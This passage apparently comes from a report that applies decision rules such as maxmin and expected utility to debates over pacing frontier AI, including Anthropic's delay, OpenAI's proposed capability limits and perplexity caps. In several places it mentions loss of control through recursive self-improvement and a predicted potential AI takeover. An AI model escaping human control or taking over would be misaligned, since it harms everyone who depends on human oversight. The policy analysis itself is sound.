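| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
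|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Amodei had argued in the September essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. None of these measures would provide that much time.

Amodei mostly weighs how much going slower would reduce risk against the drawbacks of doing so. He thinks that developers can make the risks very small but never zero, and that current models are good enough to make the extra time useful for alignment research. He would slow down only so far because he fears that authoritarian states will build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

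A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends this position with numbers. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic finishes first and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone then lowers the chance of a good outcome, even if Anthropic is unlikely to finish first, provided its presence does not make anybody else more reckless. But suppose its presence lowers both figures by 10 points, and it has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56 per cent, below the 60 per cent if it stops.

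The argument therefore depends heavily on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's example leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices.

### Limits on capability

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe the limits as a way to preserve human control but insist that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew. Altman and Brockman fear that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned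 AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This only ranks two outcomes and does not show that they would insist on ruling out the worse one. Almost everyone would prefer no superintelligence to an uncontrollable one, including an expected utility maximiser who was eager to race. The statement would be better evidence of their decision rule if it specified what chance of losing control they would accept, and whether they would judge that chance by their best estimate or by the highest figure they could not exclude.

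OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested basing shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In an ordinary weighing of pros and cons, he acknowledged that this would show competitors where the company stood, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

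Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also warned that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* supports the first concern. Among openly available models with the same perplexity, capabilities improved about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-model frontier. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

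Kaplan's reason for wanting limits is that "our uncertainties about alignment" make it necessary to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight. This is closer to ambiguity aversion, because the reason for caution is the uncertainty itself. But Kaplan may simply mean that alignment has a considerable chance of failing.

Signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a stricter limit, a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Like OpenAI's safety cases, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. A single respected estimate that the danger was small would not be enough to lift the ban, so the statement is more cautious than maximising expected utility using an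 average of the experts' estimates. However, someone convinced that superintelligence would be deadly could sign it too.

### Two worst cases

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control them, and observed that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted the option to gain time. That option has value under every decision rule in this report as long as nobody misuses it.

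Some people go further and conclude that AI development should stop because we don't know where the danger begins. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that Amodei's proposals amount to slowing to 85, when the only sensible thing to do is stop. The comparison is persuasive for a single car, but in a race where one driver's fall would kill everybody, stopping alone might not save anyone.

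The opposing argument is that a rival must not win. Amodei uses it against a complete halt, and American officials use it more broadly. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, the White House argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain wide economic and military benefits. This argument is mostly about the size of the prize and would apply to many other technologies. Fear of permanent subordination would be a different and stronger reason to race. After Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the call to slow down, but the American and Chinese governments did not (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026).

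People who argue "stop before we lose control" or "do not let the rival win" assume the worst about only one option. Suppose a race scores 48 in its worst case, as before, with a 0.2 chance of catastrophe and a 0.5 chance of victory. Suppose also that a settlement cannot end in catastrophe, but scores 45 in its worst case, with only an even chance of surviving. Someone worried about losing control compares the race's worst-case score of 48 with the 70 that a settlement scores if it is kept, and settles. Someone worried about the rival compares the settlement's worst-case score of 45 with the 76 that a race scores on the best estimate, and races.

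A maxmin chooser races because the worst-case value of racing is 48 and that of settling is 45, but would settle if the lowest chance that the settlement survived were above 0.56. Maxmin requires equal pessimism about every option, so citing one frightening possibility is not the same as using it.

Lifland's plan puts the danger of losing control of AI first and the danger of losing the race to China second. Under the plan, the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

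### Different reasons for the same restraint

Even when holding back requires a sacrifice, an observer cannot tell from the decision alone which rule the decision-maker used. Suppose three companies can each race or accept a settlement that is certain to hold. With the values from the running example, all three settle, but for different reasons.

| Reason for settling | Value of racing | Value of settling | Change that would make the company race |
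|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, with p between 0.5 and 0.9 | 60 | 70 | The range narrows to 0.65–0.75, so racing scores 72 |
| Expected utility, with a 10% chance that racing ends in catastrophe | 68.4 | 70 | The chance of catastrophe falls to 5%, so racing is worth 72.2 |
| Expected utility, with a commercial benefit of 8 from restraint | 76 | 78 | The commercial benefit disappears, so settling is worth 70 |

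In real examples, it is harder to tell ambiguity aversion from a belief that disaster is likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause and predicts a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Anyone who thinks a takeover is that likely has reason to stop, even without being averse to ambiguity. Häggström's fog also supports stopping, but without any estimate of when disaster would come.

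Commercial and political motives are also plausible. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Reuters, cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). The delay may therefore not have cost shareholders anything, though this does not show that Amodei wanted to raise the share price. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway.

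Critics of the July statement alleged regulatory capture and virtue signalling, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Anthropic had earlier called for a way to slow AI, but the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine. He told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Such suspicion would be less plausible if a company gave up a large part of its lead, but the sacrifice would not show whether the company was averse to ambiguity or thought disaster likely.

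Racing is just as hard to interpret. A government may race because it is confident of winning, because it thinks the danger is small, or because it cannot rule out betrayal and applies maxmin. Or its officials may have given these questions little thought.

A company's reaction to news would be better evidence of its motives than a single decision. If new tests confirmed its best estimate of the danger and made that estimate much more reliable, an ambiguity-averse company might resume training, while an expected utility maximiser would have no new reason to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc slowdowns. If companies stated in advance what evidence would make them stop and resume, outsiders could also begin to distinguish these motives. The outside evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies might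 learn even more if they could hear which odds executives discussed before deciding.
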